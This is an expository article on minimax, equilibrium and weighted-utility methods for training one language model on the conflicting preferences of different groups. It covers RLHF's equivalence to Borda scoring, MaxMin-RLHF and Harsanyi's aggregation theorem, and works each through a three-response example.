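# Minimax and equilibrium methods for training one AI model on the preferences of groups that disagree

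## How one model is trained on people who disagree

Minimax and equilibrium methods train one AI model on the preferences of people who want different things from it. In decision theory, a minimax (or maximin) rule picks the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Researchers have applied these ideas to language models, the programs behind chatbots, both to protect the group of users whom a model serves worst and to find a model whose responses do at least as well as those of any rival. The usual practice of pooling everyone's judgements and training on the pool aims at neither goal.

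Pooling people's preferences can do harm because people disagree about many everyday requests. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 ordinary chatbot prompts and picked a favourite from four responses to each. Most of the responses differed along two dimensions long used in surveys of world values: traditional versus secular, and physical and economic security versus self-expression. Scores clustered around the middle, but in every country a substantial share of people clearly favoured each of the four combinations of these values. For example, one person who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" may want a reply that draws on faith, while another may want faith left out. Groups also differ in how they judge the quality of responses. *Operationalizing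 Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) found that Black or African American participants rated responses as 58% more sensitive than White participants did, and that people aged 51 to 60 rated them about 41% less helpful than younger people did.

Some developers adapt their models to different users. But a model also has default behaviour that everybody gets, and training has to set that default.

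### From comparisons to a policy

A prompt $x$ is what the user types, and a response $y$ is the text the model returns. A policy $\pi$ is the model viewed as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses, so $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. For a single prompt this distribution is a lottery, so a user who asks the same thing twice can get different responses. Preference training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a model that has already learned to write from a large body of text and to follow instructions from worked examples.

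The standard recipe from there is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. Write $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ for the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$. To turn these choices into a score, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of a preference a logistic function of the difference between two rewards:

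$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each is chosen half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is chosen about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 is chosen about 95% of the time. The same formula can describe a single person with utilities $u$ if we add a number $\eta$, called the comparison sharpness, for how reliably the person's choices follow those utilities. The person then chooses $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\eta\,(u(y)-u(y')))$. When $\eta$ is near zero, the person chooses almost at random, and when it is very large, the person almost always chooses the response with the higher utility.

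Reward learning runs the formula backwards. Given a pile of comparisons, each with a winner $y^+$ and a loser $y^-$, the developer looks for the reward function that makes the observed choices most likely, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

In practice $r$ is itself a neural network, the reward model, which can score responses that no annotator ever saw. The last step adjusts the policy so that its responses earn high rewards while it stays close to where it started:

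$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as they part, and $\beta$ sets the price of each unit. Without the penalty, training could wreck abilities that the reference policy already has. For an idealised policy that can take any shape, the problem has an exact solution:

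$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Because $\beta$ divides the reward inside an exponential, small differences in reward produce large differences in behaviour when the penalty is weak. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but it makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption.

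None of these formulas includes a variable for who made the comparison. The fitting procedure produces one reward function for everybody and treats disagreement as noise around it. For a single pair of responses, the fitted reward is the same whether a 60–40 split comes from like-minded people who find the two nearly equal or from two camps that are each certain of opposite answers.

### Pooling as a voting rule

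If there is no common reward to recover, what does the fitting procedure recover? Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, gave the answer for RLHF, and it turns out to be an eighteenth-century election method. The Borda score of a response, after the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative:

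$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big],$$

where $D$ is the distribution from which the compared responses come. The theorem assumes unlimited data and an unrestricted reward, meaning that each response may receive any score whatever, independently of the others. Under those conditions the reward that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses exactly by their Borda scores: $r(y) > r(y')$ if and only if $\text{Borda}(y) > \text{Borda}(y')$.

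The proof is short, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give it in a form that is easy to follow. Differentiate the loss with respect to the reward of one response $y$ and set the result to zero. What comes out is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \text{Borda}(y).$$

So at the optimum, the win rate that the fitted rewards predict for $y$ against the field equals the win rate that annotators actually gave it. The left-hand side is one and the same function of $r(y)$ for every response, and it rises strictly with $r(y)$. A higher Borda score therefore requires a higher reward, and the other way round. No step assumes that the choices really came from a Bradley-Terry model, which is why the result covers a population split into camps. (The equation itself goes back to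 Ernst Zermelo's work of 1929 on scoring tournaments, although Zermelo and several later authors did assume the model.)

One small example illustrates this rule and all the others. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. Group 1 is 60% of the population and group 2 is 40%. Their utilities are as follows.

| Response | Utility for group 1 (60%) | Utility for group 2 (40%) |
|---|---|---|
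| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A is the first group's favourite and worthless to the second, B is the reverse, and C is a compromise that both find middling. Suppose everyone always picks the response with the higher utility. The two groups then disagree on every pair, and each pair splits 60–40. The table below shows the pooled comparisons, and each cell gives the share of people who prefer the row to the column.

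| | over A | over B | over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | – |

Averaging each row gives Borda scores of 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, so pooled training favours A. Some authors also count each response as tying with itself, which moves the scores towards one half but does not change their order.

If all pairs are equally common, the fitted rewards are about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. These are a compromise, because no rewards fit the data well. If 60% prefer A to C and 60% prefer C to B, the Bradley-Terry model implies that 69% prefer A to B, but the true figure is 60%. Suppose the reference policy gives each response one third of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy gives A 43% of the time, C 33% and B 25%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives A 93% of the time, although only 60% of people prefer A in each comparison.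 Group 2's average utility then falls to 0.035, from 0.5 under the reference policy.

Pooled training does not always follow the majority. If group 2's utilities for B and C are swapped, C becomes its favourite and B its middle option. A majority of 60% still prefers A to each of the others, so A is what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. But everybody now prefers C to B, which raises C's Borda score to 0.7, against 0.6 for A, and pooled training favours C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from Borda. Whether it is a failure depends on the goal. Borda rewards broad acceptability, which in the altered example gives group 2 its favourite while group 1 still gets a utility of 0.6. A long-standing objection, which Halpern and colleagues also record, is that rewarding broad acceptability tends to favour bland options.

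Pooling also doesn't add up how much people care. If we return to the original utilities and raise group 1's utility for C from 0.6 to 0.99, its members would hardly notice if the model gave C instead of A, and group 2 would gain a good deal. But group 1 still chooses A over C when asked, so no comparison changes and A still wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical college-admissions assistant whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them mildly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but for the minority who need the grant, the information determines whether they can see a way to afford college. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to mention the grant less.

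Real pipelines depart from the theorem in several ways, with different effects. A reward model scores every prompt and response with the same parameters, so the scores are not independent of each other. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that for simple (linear) reward models this can break even unanimity, so that the learned reward ranks a response below one that every annotator likes less. The scores also depend on which responses are in the comparison set, and a language model tends to produce many near-copies of the same answer. Many developers also replace the split on each pair with a single majority label before they fit anything, which discards the 40%. In the example, A then wins two contests, C wins one and B wins none. Every variant still contains a rule for settling conflict, but usually nobody chose it for that purpose.

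### What a pooled reward costs the minority

The first attempt to put a lower bound on that cost came in 2024. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved what they called an impossibility result for training with a single reward. Let $r_g$ be the reward that fits group $g$'s own comparisons, and let $F_g(\pi)$ be what the training step would maximise if group $g$ were the whole population, that is, the expected value of $r_g$ minus the KL penalty. Let $\pi_g$ be the policy that maximises it. The alignment gap of a policy $\pi$ for group $g$ is the shortfall

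$$\text{Gap}_g(\pi) = F_g(\pi_g) - F_g(\pi).$$

The argument has three steps. First, fitting one reward to the pooled data amounts to fitting the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group share (the fraction of the data each group supplies). In the three-response example, the pooled chance of choosing A over B is 0.6, which is 0.4 away from group 1's chance of 1 and 0.6 away from group 2's chance of 0. The smaller group is always further from the average. Second, if the predicted choices differ by some amount, the underlying rewards must differ by at least a proportionate amount. Third, different rewards lead to different optimal policies, and any policy other than $\pi_g$ scores strictly worse on $F_g$.

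The result is a lower bound on the gap. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share shrinks. A weaker KL penalty also raises it, because the policy then follows the pooled reward further. The constant in the printed theorem is best ignored, because the proof squares the distance between the rewards but does not square the numerator of its lower bound on that distance. The printed bound is therefore stronger than the argument supports. Correcting this changes the size of the bound but not the direction of any effect.

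The theorem is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests, however, because the gap is not specific to pooled rewards. With the KL penalty, each group has exactly one best policy. If two groups have different best policies, no single policy can match both, so at least one group has a positive gap however the developer trains the model. In the example without the KL penalty, a policy that chooses A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$ has a gap of $1 - a - 0.6c$ for group 1 and $1 - b - 0.5c$ for group 2. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the two gaps add up to $1 - 0.1c$, which is never below 0.9. Pooled training chooses A, which leaves the whole gap with group 2. Another rule could divide the gap differently but could not eliminate it.

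Some of the harm in practice comes from neglecting a group's preferences even when they don't conflict with those of other groups, and this harm is avoidable. In one experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, to write film reviews for a simulated population in which 80% wanted positive sentiment and 20% wanted brevity. These preferences are compatible, but the model trained on a single reward wrote positive, long-winded reviews. Their alternative method, which learns a reward for each group and trains for whichever group is doing worst, produced reviews that were both positive and brief.

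Their other test examined only the reward model and used preferences that do conflict. GPT-4 simulated the annotators. One group of users wanted responses that an elementary school pupil could easily understand, and the other wanted responses that only a doctoral student in the field could follow. The experimenters varied the ratio of the two groups in the training data, trained one reward model on each mixture, and measured how often it predicted each group's choices.

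| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.42 |

The reward model's accuracy in predicting the minority's choices fell from 0.704 to 0.42, while its accuracy for the majority rose from 0.668 to 0.716. Most of the minority's drop had occurred by the time the majority was twice as large, when the model predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss. Accuracy was only a little lower when the minority was much smaller. So a group can lose its influence on a pooled reward without being tiny. It is hard to say how far this applies to real people, since the users were simulated and given opposite tastes by design.

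Newer studies of real survey respondents complicate the picture of a majority that wins and a minority that loses. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) had seven open reward models, most of them from 2023, score the possible answers to American opinion-poll questions, and compared the scores with the answers of 60 demographic groups. How well the scores matched people's answers overall depended mainly on the model. The ranking of groups by how well the models matched them was much more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 across the seven models (0.91 among income groups, but only 0.3 among ethnic groups). The best-matched people were Southerners with less formal education, which is surprising given the usual worry about whom these systems favour.

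A model can also match a group's opinions without serving it well. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that the chatbots of the time did worse for users with less education or weaker English, and worst for users with both. The two studies tested different systems, so the contrast between them is limited evidence, but it suggests that which group is worst served depends on what counts as service.

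Preference data can also be biased before anyone votes, because annotators can only choose among the responses they see. When Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer their survey prompts in English, nearly all the answers expressed secular, self-expressive values, and they matched only 41% of the human preference scores. Four responses sampled from one model included at least one with traditional values just 15% of the time. In the example, this would be like never offering B. Group 2 could vote for C over A, but no amount of data would show that it wanted something else. Asking a model to write four responses that represent diverse values partly fixes the problem, raising the figure from 15% to 60%.

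Training on the same amount of data for each group can still widen the gaps between groups. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four small open models separately to each of 13 American groups, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. Within each division, every group got the same number of training pairs on the same questions. Under DPO, every group's adapted model got better at picking that group's most common answer. But the gap between the best- and worst-served groups grew in every division, and for politics, gender and marital status it grew by more than chance in the choice of test questions would explain. Democrats started ahead of Republicans and gained more, which roughly doubled the gap. Women started behind men, gained about three times as much, and overtook them. Conflict between groups cannot be the cause,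 because each group had its own model. Some groups' answers are evidently easier to teach, but the experiment does not show why.

### The worst-served group and the strongest rival

If some gap is unavoidable, a developer needs a rule for dividing it, and one family of candidates starts from a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. Take a game between two players in which whatever one wins the other loses. Each has a finite list of moves, and each may pick a move at random with whatever probabilities they like. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that every such game has a value: the first player has a lottery over moves that secures at least that much on average, whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has a lottery that holds the first player to no more than that. In symbols, with $M$ the table of the first player's winnings and $p$ and $q$ the two lotteries,

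$$\max_p \min_q\, p^{\top} M q \;=\; \min_q \max_p\, p^{\top} M q.$$

The equation means that a player loses nothing by revealing their lottery first. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face, and the other wins if they differ. A player who has to show heads or tails first always loses, but one who announces only that they will toss their coin breaks even on average against any opponent.

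Work on preference training uses this mathematics for two separate problems, and because both come out as a maximum over a minimum they are easy to run together:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{g}\; U_g(\pi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

On the left, $U_g(\pi)$ is the expected utility of group $g$ under the policy, and the imaginary opponent picks a group. This is maximin over groups, which guards against serving some group badly. On the right, the opponent picks a rival policy $\pi'$, and the payoff is the chance that a random member of the population prefers the first policy's response to the rival's. The solution guards against losing a head-to-head comparison. For a single prompt it is a maximal lottery, and Nash learning from human feedback is an attempt to train a whole model towards it. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao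 and colleagues, 2026) covers the two separately, under the headings "heterogeneous preferences" and "general preference".

The two tables in the example are the payoff tables of the two games, once the blank cells in the second, where a response meets itself, are filled with one half. To use the table of utilities, which belongs to the first problem, a developer has to know who belongs to which group and have utilities that are comparable between groups. The table of pooled comparisons, which belongs to the second, requires only the comparisons that RLHF already collects. A solution to the first problem guarantees every group a minimum utility, while a solution to the second is guaranteed to win at least half of its comparisons against any rival across the population as a whole. How much average utility the second solution may sacrifice, called its distortion, is a separate question.

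The difference is clearest when group sizes change. If group 1 grows from 60% of the population to 90%, every number in the second table changes, but the first table stays the same.

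## Harsanyi's theorem and the weighted sum of group utilities

One way to choose a policy is to multiply each group's utility by a weight, add the results and take the policy with the highest total. Utilitarian philosophers have recommended sums of this kind since the eighteenth century, but they gave almost no reason for adding utilities instead of combining them in some other way, as Greaves observes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi supplied a reason by proving that only a weighted sum satisfies a set of assumptions about rational choice and unanimity, none of which mentions addition.

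### From rational choice to a sum

The theorem has three premises, all about how to rank lotteries. The first is that each person ranks them by expected utility. Such a ranking covers every pair of lotteries, has no cycles or sudden jumps, and satisfies independence. Independence means that someone who prefers lottery $p$ to lottery $q$ also prefers a coin toss between $p$ and $r$ to a coin toss between $q$ and $r$, whatever $r$ is. The same holds for any other odds. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a person whose ranking has these properties chooses as if comparing the averages of some utility function $u$. Only the zero point and the unit of $u$ are arbitrary, so $2u + 5$ represents the same preferences as $u$.

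The second premise is that the social ranking, by which a developer would judge policies, also follows expected utility. The third is the Pareto condition. If everyone finds $p$ at least as good as $q$, the social ranking must put $p$ at least as high, and strictly higher if anyone strictly prefers it. Write $U_i(p)$ for person $i$'s expected utility from lottery $p$, and $W(p)$ for the social value. Harsanyi's conclusion is that

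$$W(p) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, U_i(p) + c, \qquad \lambda_i > 0.$$

To see why, take a lottery and list everyone's expected utilities. If two lotteries have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so by the Pareto condition $W$ must give them the same value. $W$ therefore depends on nothing except the list, and we can write it as $f(U_1(p), \dots, U_n(p))$. Now toss a coin between $p$ and $q$. Each person's expected utility becomes the average of the two, and since $W$ is an expected utility as well, so does its value. For any two lists $v$ and $w$ this gives

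$$f\big(\tfrac12 v + \tfrac12 w\big) = \tfrac12 f(v) + \tfrac12 f(w),$$

and the same holds for other odds. A function that respects every mixture in this way has no curvature, so it must be a weighted sum plus a constant. The strict half of the Pareto condition then allows us to choose positive weights. Mongin (1994) works with a version that assumes only the indifference half. The sum survives, but nothing prevents a negative weight.

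In the three-response example, if group 1 has weight $\lambda$ and group 2 has weight $1-\lambda$, then A has value $\lambda$, B has value $1-\lambda$, and C has value $0.6\lambda + 0.5(1-\lambda) = 0.5 + 0.1\lambda$. A developer who judges A and C equally good thereby sets $\lambda = 5/9$. This weight gives A and C a value of 5/9 each and B a value of 4/9, and it determines every other comparison between lotteries. Nebel cites the philosopher John Broome's view that making such judgements is how we compare one person's gains with another's.

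### Where the weights come from

The premises do not determine the weights. A developer can satisfy them by giving group 1 a weight of 0.99 or 0.01, so John Weymark, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991), describes Harsanyi's results as derivations of "weighted utilitarian" rules. A weight also has no meaning until someone has put the groups' utilities on a common scale, because doubling a group's utility numbers and halving its weight leaves the weighted sum unchanged.

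Harsanyi had published a separate argument in 1953 that does fix the weights. He imagined an impartial observer who must choose a policy without knowing which member of society they will turn out to be, and who has the same chance of being each one. The argument also needs what Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) call the Acceptance principle: when the observer imagines being a particular person, they adopt that person's preferences. An observer who maximises expected utility then ranks policies by the average over all $n$ people, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i U_i$. (John Rawls put people behind a similar veil of ignorance and arrived at maximin, which Harsanyi attacked.)

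Giving people equal weight means weighting groups by their share of the population. The observer in the example has a 60% chance of landing in group 1, so that group gets 60% of the weight. The argument would support equal group weights only if the observer had the same chance of belonging to either group, whatever their sizes. That is a different moral idea, closer to a legislature that gives every region the same number of seats.

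Other authors derive equal weights without the observer. Mongin (2010) adds an anonymity condition, under which it makes no difference who has which utility function. Stating this condition requires several possible sets of utility functions, whereas Harsanyi's theorem needs only one. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, start from Harsanyi's theorem and add axioms that lead to setting each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, then adding up the utilities with equal weights. Their two versions differ in whether "best" and "worst" refer to the options on offer or to every conceivable option. The utilities in the example already run from 0 to 1, so either version gives share weights if A, B and C are the only conceivable options.

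### The example with and without a KL penalty

The choice between share weights and equal weights changes the winner.

| Response | Share weights (0.6 and 0.4) | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.56 | 0.55 |

C beats A when $0.5 + 0.1\lambda > \lambda$, which means $\lambda < 5/9$, and it beats B when $\lambda > 5/11$. The compromise C is therefore chosen only when group 1's weight is between about 0.455 and 0.556. Raising the weight from 0.55 to 0.56 switches everybody from C to A, and group 2's utility drops from 0.5 to zero. This sensitivity is a concern because no developer could justify a weight to the second decimal place.

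The KL penalty removes the jump. The training objective becomes $\sum_g \lambda_g\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u_g] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and its solution has the same form as before, with the weighted sum in place of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\lambda u_1(y) + (1-\lambda)u_2(y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives each response a third of the time, the trained policy changes gradually.

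| Group 1's weight | Winner without penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | C | 27% | 27% | 45% |
| 0.55 | C | 41% | 15% | 43% |
| 0.56 | A | 44% | 13% | 42% |
| 0.60 | A | 55% | 7% | 37% |

Group 2's average utility is 0.26 under share weights, compared with 0.035 under pooled training with the same $\beta$. Part of this difference comes from units, since halving $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling all the utilities. The rest arises because C's pooled reward was midway between those of A and B, whereas its weighted sum is only slightly below A's.

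The formula can also be written as a weighted geometric mean, $\pi^* \propto \pi_1^{\lambda}\,\pi_2^{1-\lambda}$, where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the policies that each group would get if it were the whole population. In the example, group 1's own policy would produce C less than 2% of the time and group 2's less than 1% of the time, because each group much prefers another response. The equally weighted geometric mean of these policies produces C 45% of the time, because C is the only response that neither policy nearly rules out. Alternating between the two policies would almost never produce C.

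The drawback of this smoothness is that, at equal weights, the penalised policy still gives A and B 27% of the time each. A coin toss between A and B yields an expected utility of 0.5 to each group, while C yields 0.6 and 0.5. But the penalty also makes available mixtures that weights alone cannot single out. Half A and half C lies on the Pareto frontier, but without a penalty it maximises the weighted sum only at $\lambda = 5/9$, where every other mixture of A and C ties with it.

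### Fair lotteries, equality and the meaning of utility

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise that the social ranking should follow expected utility. With equal weights, A, B and a coin toss between them are each worth 0.5. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both sides a chance. No weighted sum can rank the coin toss above both A and B, because a lottery's value is the average of its outcomes' values, and an average never exceeds the largest of them.

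Defenders reply that after the toss one side still has everything and the other nothing, so it is unclear what anyone has gained. They may instead count fairness as part of the outcome, so that "B, after a fair draw" differs from "B, because the developer said so" and can have a higher utility. This preserves the premise but also makes the premise hard to violate.

The objection changes somewhat for a chatbot, because it answers the same kind of prompt millions of times. A 50–50 policy actually gives each group its favourite half the time, rather than just a chance of it. Each group ends up with a utility of 0.5, instead of one getting 1 and the other 0. The weighted sum is still the same in both cases, so the objection is now about how unequally the groups fare rather than about their chances.

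The Pareto condition faces a similar objection. Suppose one policy gives both groups utility 1 or both utility 0, depending on a fair coin flip, while another uses the flip to choose which group gets 1 and which gets 0. Each group's expected utility is 0.5 under both policies, so the condition requires indifference between them. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the condition, because only the first policy guarantees an equal result.

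Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem record how people choose among risks and need not measure welfare. Group 1's 0.6 for C means that its members are indifferent between C for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B. C may leave them 60% of the way from B to A in welfare, or it may leave them much nearer to B and they accept it because they dislike gambling. If welfare were the square of the utility number, C would be worth 0.36 to group 1 and 0.25 to group 2. With equal weights, C would then have an average welfare of about 0.31, compared with 0.5 for A and B, even though C has the highest sum of utilities.

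Weymark developed the point, arguing that Harsanyi gave no reason to think that a scale built from attitudes to risk matches a scale of well-being, so the theorem may be correct without supporting utilitarianism. When welfare is the square of utility, one can describe the same social ranking as a sum of utilities or as a sum of square roots of welfare, and the second formula gives extra priority to people who are badly off.

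Greaves defends Harsanyi and calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that words such as "well-being" had no definite numerical scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi could not have confused utility with some quantity that utilitarians already had in mind. He chose a scale that the earlier theory had left unspecified.

The issue matters more for a developer, because preference data introduce yet another utility scale. Annotators usually compare two definite responses, and the fitted rewards reflect how consistently people choose, not which gambles they would accept. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) rely on Harsanyi's theorem in *The Sign Estimator*, but note that their utilities concern definite outcomes while the theorem's concern lotteries. Adding up fitted rewards therefore requires an assumption that the theorem does not supply.

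### When groups believe different things

The argument so far assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. When people differ in their beliefs as well as their tastes, a social ranking based on expected utility cannot also satisfy the Pareto condition, as Philippe Mongin showed in the 1990s in results summarised by Peitler and Schlag. Most solutions weaken one of these two requirements.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, keeps the Pareto condition and gives up fixed weights. The setting is two parties, for instance two countries, that build an AI system together and know that they disagree about how the world works. Because the system can choose at random between policies at the start, the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex set, and every Pareto-optimal policy maximises

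$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1] + \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2]$$

for some weights, where $\mathbb{E}_g$ uses group $g$'s own beliefs. Now split each expectation according to what the system might observe. Group $g$'s stake in what happens after observations $h$ counts in proportion to $P_g(h)$, the probability that the group gave those observations in advance. After $h$, the system must therefore act as if group $g$'s weight were

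$$\lambda_g(h) = \frac{\lambda_g\,P_g(h)}{\lambda_1 P_1(h) + \lambda_2 P_2(h)}.$$

This weight update has the form of Bayes' rule, but it updates influence instead of beliefs. A group that predicted the observations better gains more influence over what the system pursues. If the groups have the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel and the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

Critch gives the example of a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each get utility 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the cake when it looks red and Bob the cake when it looks green, each expects a utility of $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. Both prefer that to an even split, which gives each of them 20. Every policy that uses fixed weights on their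 utilities leaves at least one of them expecting less than 27.

In the three-response example, small differences in belief are enough. Suppose the model answers the prompt once now and once after each of two monthly statistics, which can rise or fall. Group 1 thinks the chance of a rise each month is 60%, group 2 thinks it is 50%, and the groups start with equal weights.

| Observed so far | Group 1's weight | Response |
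|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.500 | C |
| Rise | 0.545 | C |
| Rise, rise | 0.590 | A |
| One rise and one fall | 0.490 | C |
| Fall | 0.444 | B |
| Fall, fall | 0.390 | B |

After one rise, group 1's weight is $0.6/(0.6+0.5)$. After two rises, it is $0.36/(0.36+0.25)$, which is above 5/9, so the response changes to A. The statistic can be unrelated to the prompt.

Critch admits that it is a little counterintuitive to reward good predictions with influence over goals, but argues that the parties must accept this or pass up a deal they both want. The deal is somewhat suspect, though, because Alice and Bob want it only because they disagree about the facts. Each expects 27, but whatever colour appears, one gets 30 and the other gets nothing, while an even split would have given them 40 in total. Greaves cites Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont for the view that we should defer to people about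 their tastes but not about the facts. On that view, a developer should keep the weights fixed and use the best available probabilities. Pareto optimality alone would permit a policy that serves only Alice, so the starting weights must be set some other way, such as by bargaining.

### Objections to using the theorem for AI

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject summed preferences as the goal for AI systems that serve many people. One of their reasons is that the data often do not contain the preferences the theorem is about. Harsanyi's sum makes most sense for preferences about one's own welfare, but annotators usually judge whether a response is helpful or harmless, which may have little to do with how well off they are. If most annotators do not notice a demeaning stereotype, adding up their judgements of harm also misses it, and it may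 be better to give more weight to the people the stereotype targets. In another of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but copyright holders might deserve a veto if the question is what is right, all things considered.

A developer can accept much of this and still believe in utilitarianism. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate the standard for judging an outcome from the procedure that best achieves it, and a utilitarian might well choose a procedure with vetoes. Their deeper objection is that people's values may not fit on any single scale. A person may find two options incomparable, and then has no utility function to put into the sum. Comparisons between people then need a moral justification that utility theory cannot provide.

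They also argue that maximising humanity's total preferences is computationally intractable and runs against the incentives of every developer able to try. These are good reasons not to give one central planner control of the world, but they have little bearing on how to choose a default reply to a prompt. They propose a contractualist alternative in which people negotiate norms for each kind of system according to its role, and the norms should be ones that nobody can reasonably reject. In the three-response example, a norm that let each group veto a response it finds worthless would exclude A and B and leave C. Where actual agreement fails, they propose norms that people would hypothetically agree to, or separate systems for separate users. Neither option helps much when the dispute is over a shared default and the groups also disagree about what is reasonable.

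### Approximating the sum

Real training does not satisfy the theorem's premises exactly, and the simple reward models that Halpern and colleagues discuss can even violate unanimity. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that the theorem still holds approximately when violations of the Pareto condition are small. Suppose that whenever everyone finds $x$ at least as good as $y$, the developer's utility for $x$ is at most $\varepsilon$ below that for $y$. Then some weighted sum with nonnegative weights is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the developer's utility for every lottery. The converse also holds.

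The proof uses a minimax theorem. One player chooses the weights, and an opponent chooses the pair of lotteries on which the weighted sum and the developer's utility disagree most about the difference in value. The theorem implies that the result is the same if the opponent moves first. The opponent's best choice is then a pair that everyone ranks one way and the developer ranks the other way, and that disagreement is at most $\varepsilon$.

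But the weighted sum in the approximate theorem can give a group no weight. Suppose a developer starts from the share-weighted values and lowers C's value from 0.56 to 0.46 for blandness. A lottery with 60% A and 40% B then has a higher value than C, at 0.52, although group 1 is indifferent between the two and group 2 prefers C. This is the worst violation, so $\varepsilon = 0.06$ and some weighted sum must come within 0.03. The one that does is $0.2\,u_1 + 0.37$, which leaves out group 2.

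Estimating the sum is a separate problem. A developer who accepts share weights needs the population's average utility for each response, and comparisons from an unlabelled mixture of people do not reveal it in general. Aouad and colleagues show how standard reward learning gets it wrong. Describe each person by a vector $\theta$ that says how much they value each feature of a response. If the differences between the compared responses follow a normal distribution, the fitted reward points in the direction of

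$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[w(\theta)\,\theta\big], \qquad w(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma'(X^{\top}\theta)\big],$$

where $X$ is the difference in features between two responses. The slope $\sigma' = \sigma(1-\sigma)$ is also the variance of the person's choice. It equals 0.25 for somebody who chooses at random and about 0.05 for somebody who chooses the same way 95% of the time, so the method discounts the tastes of people who know what they want.

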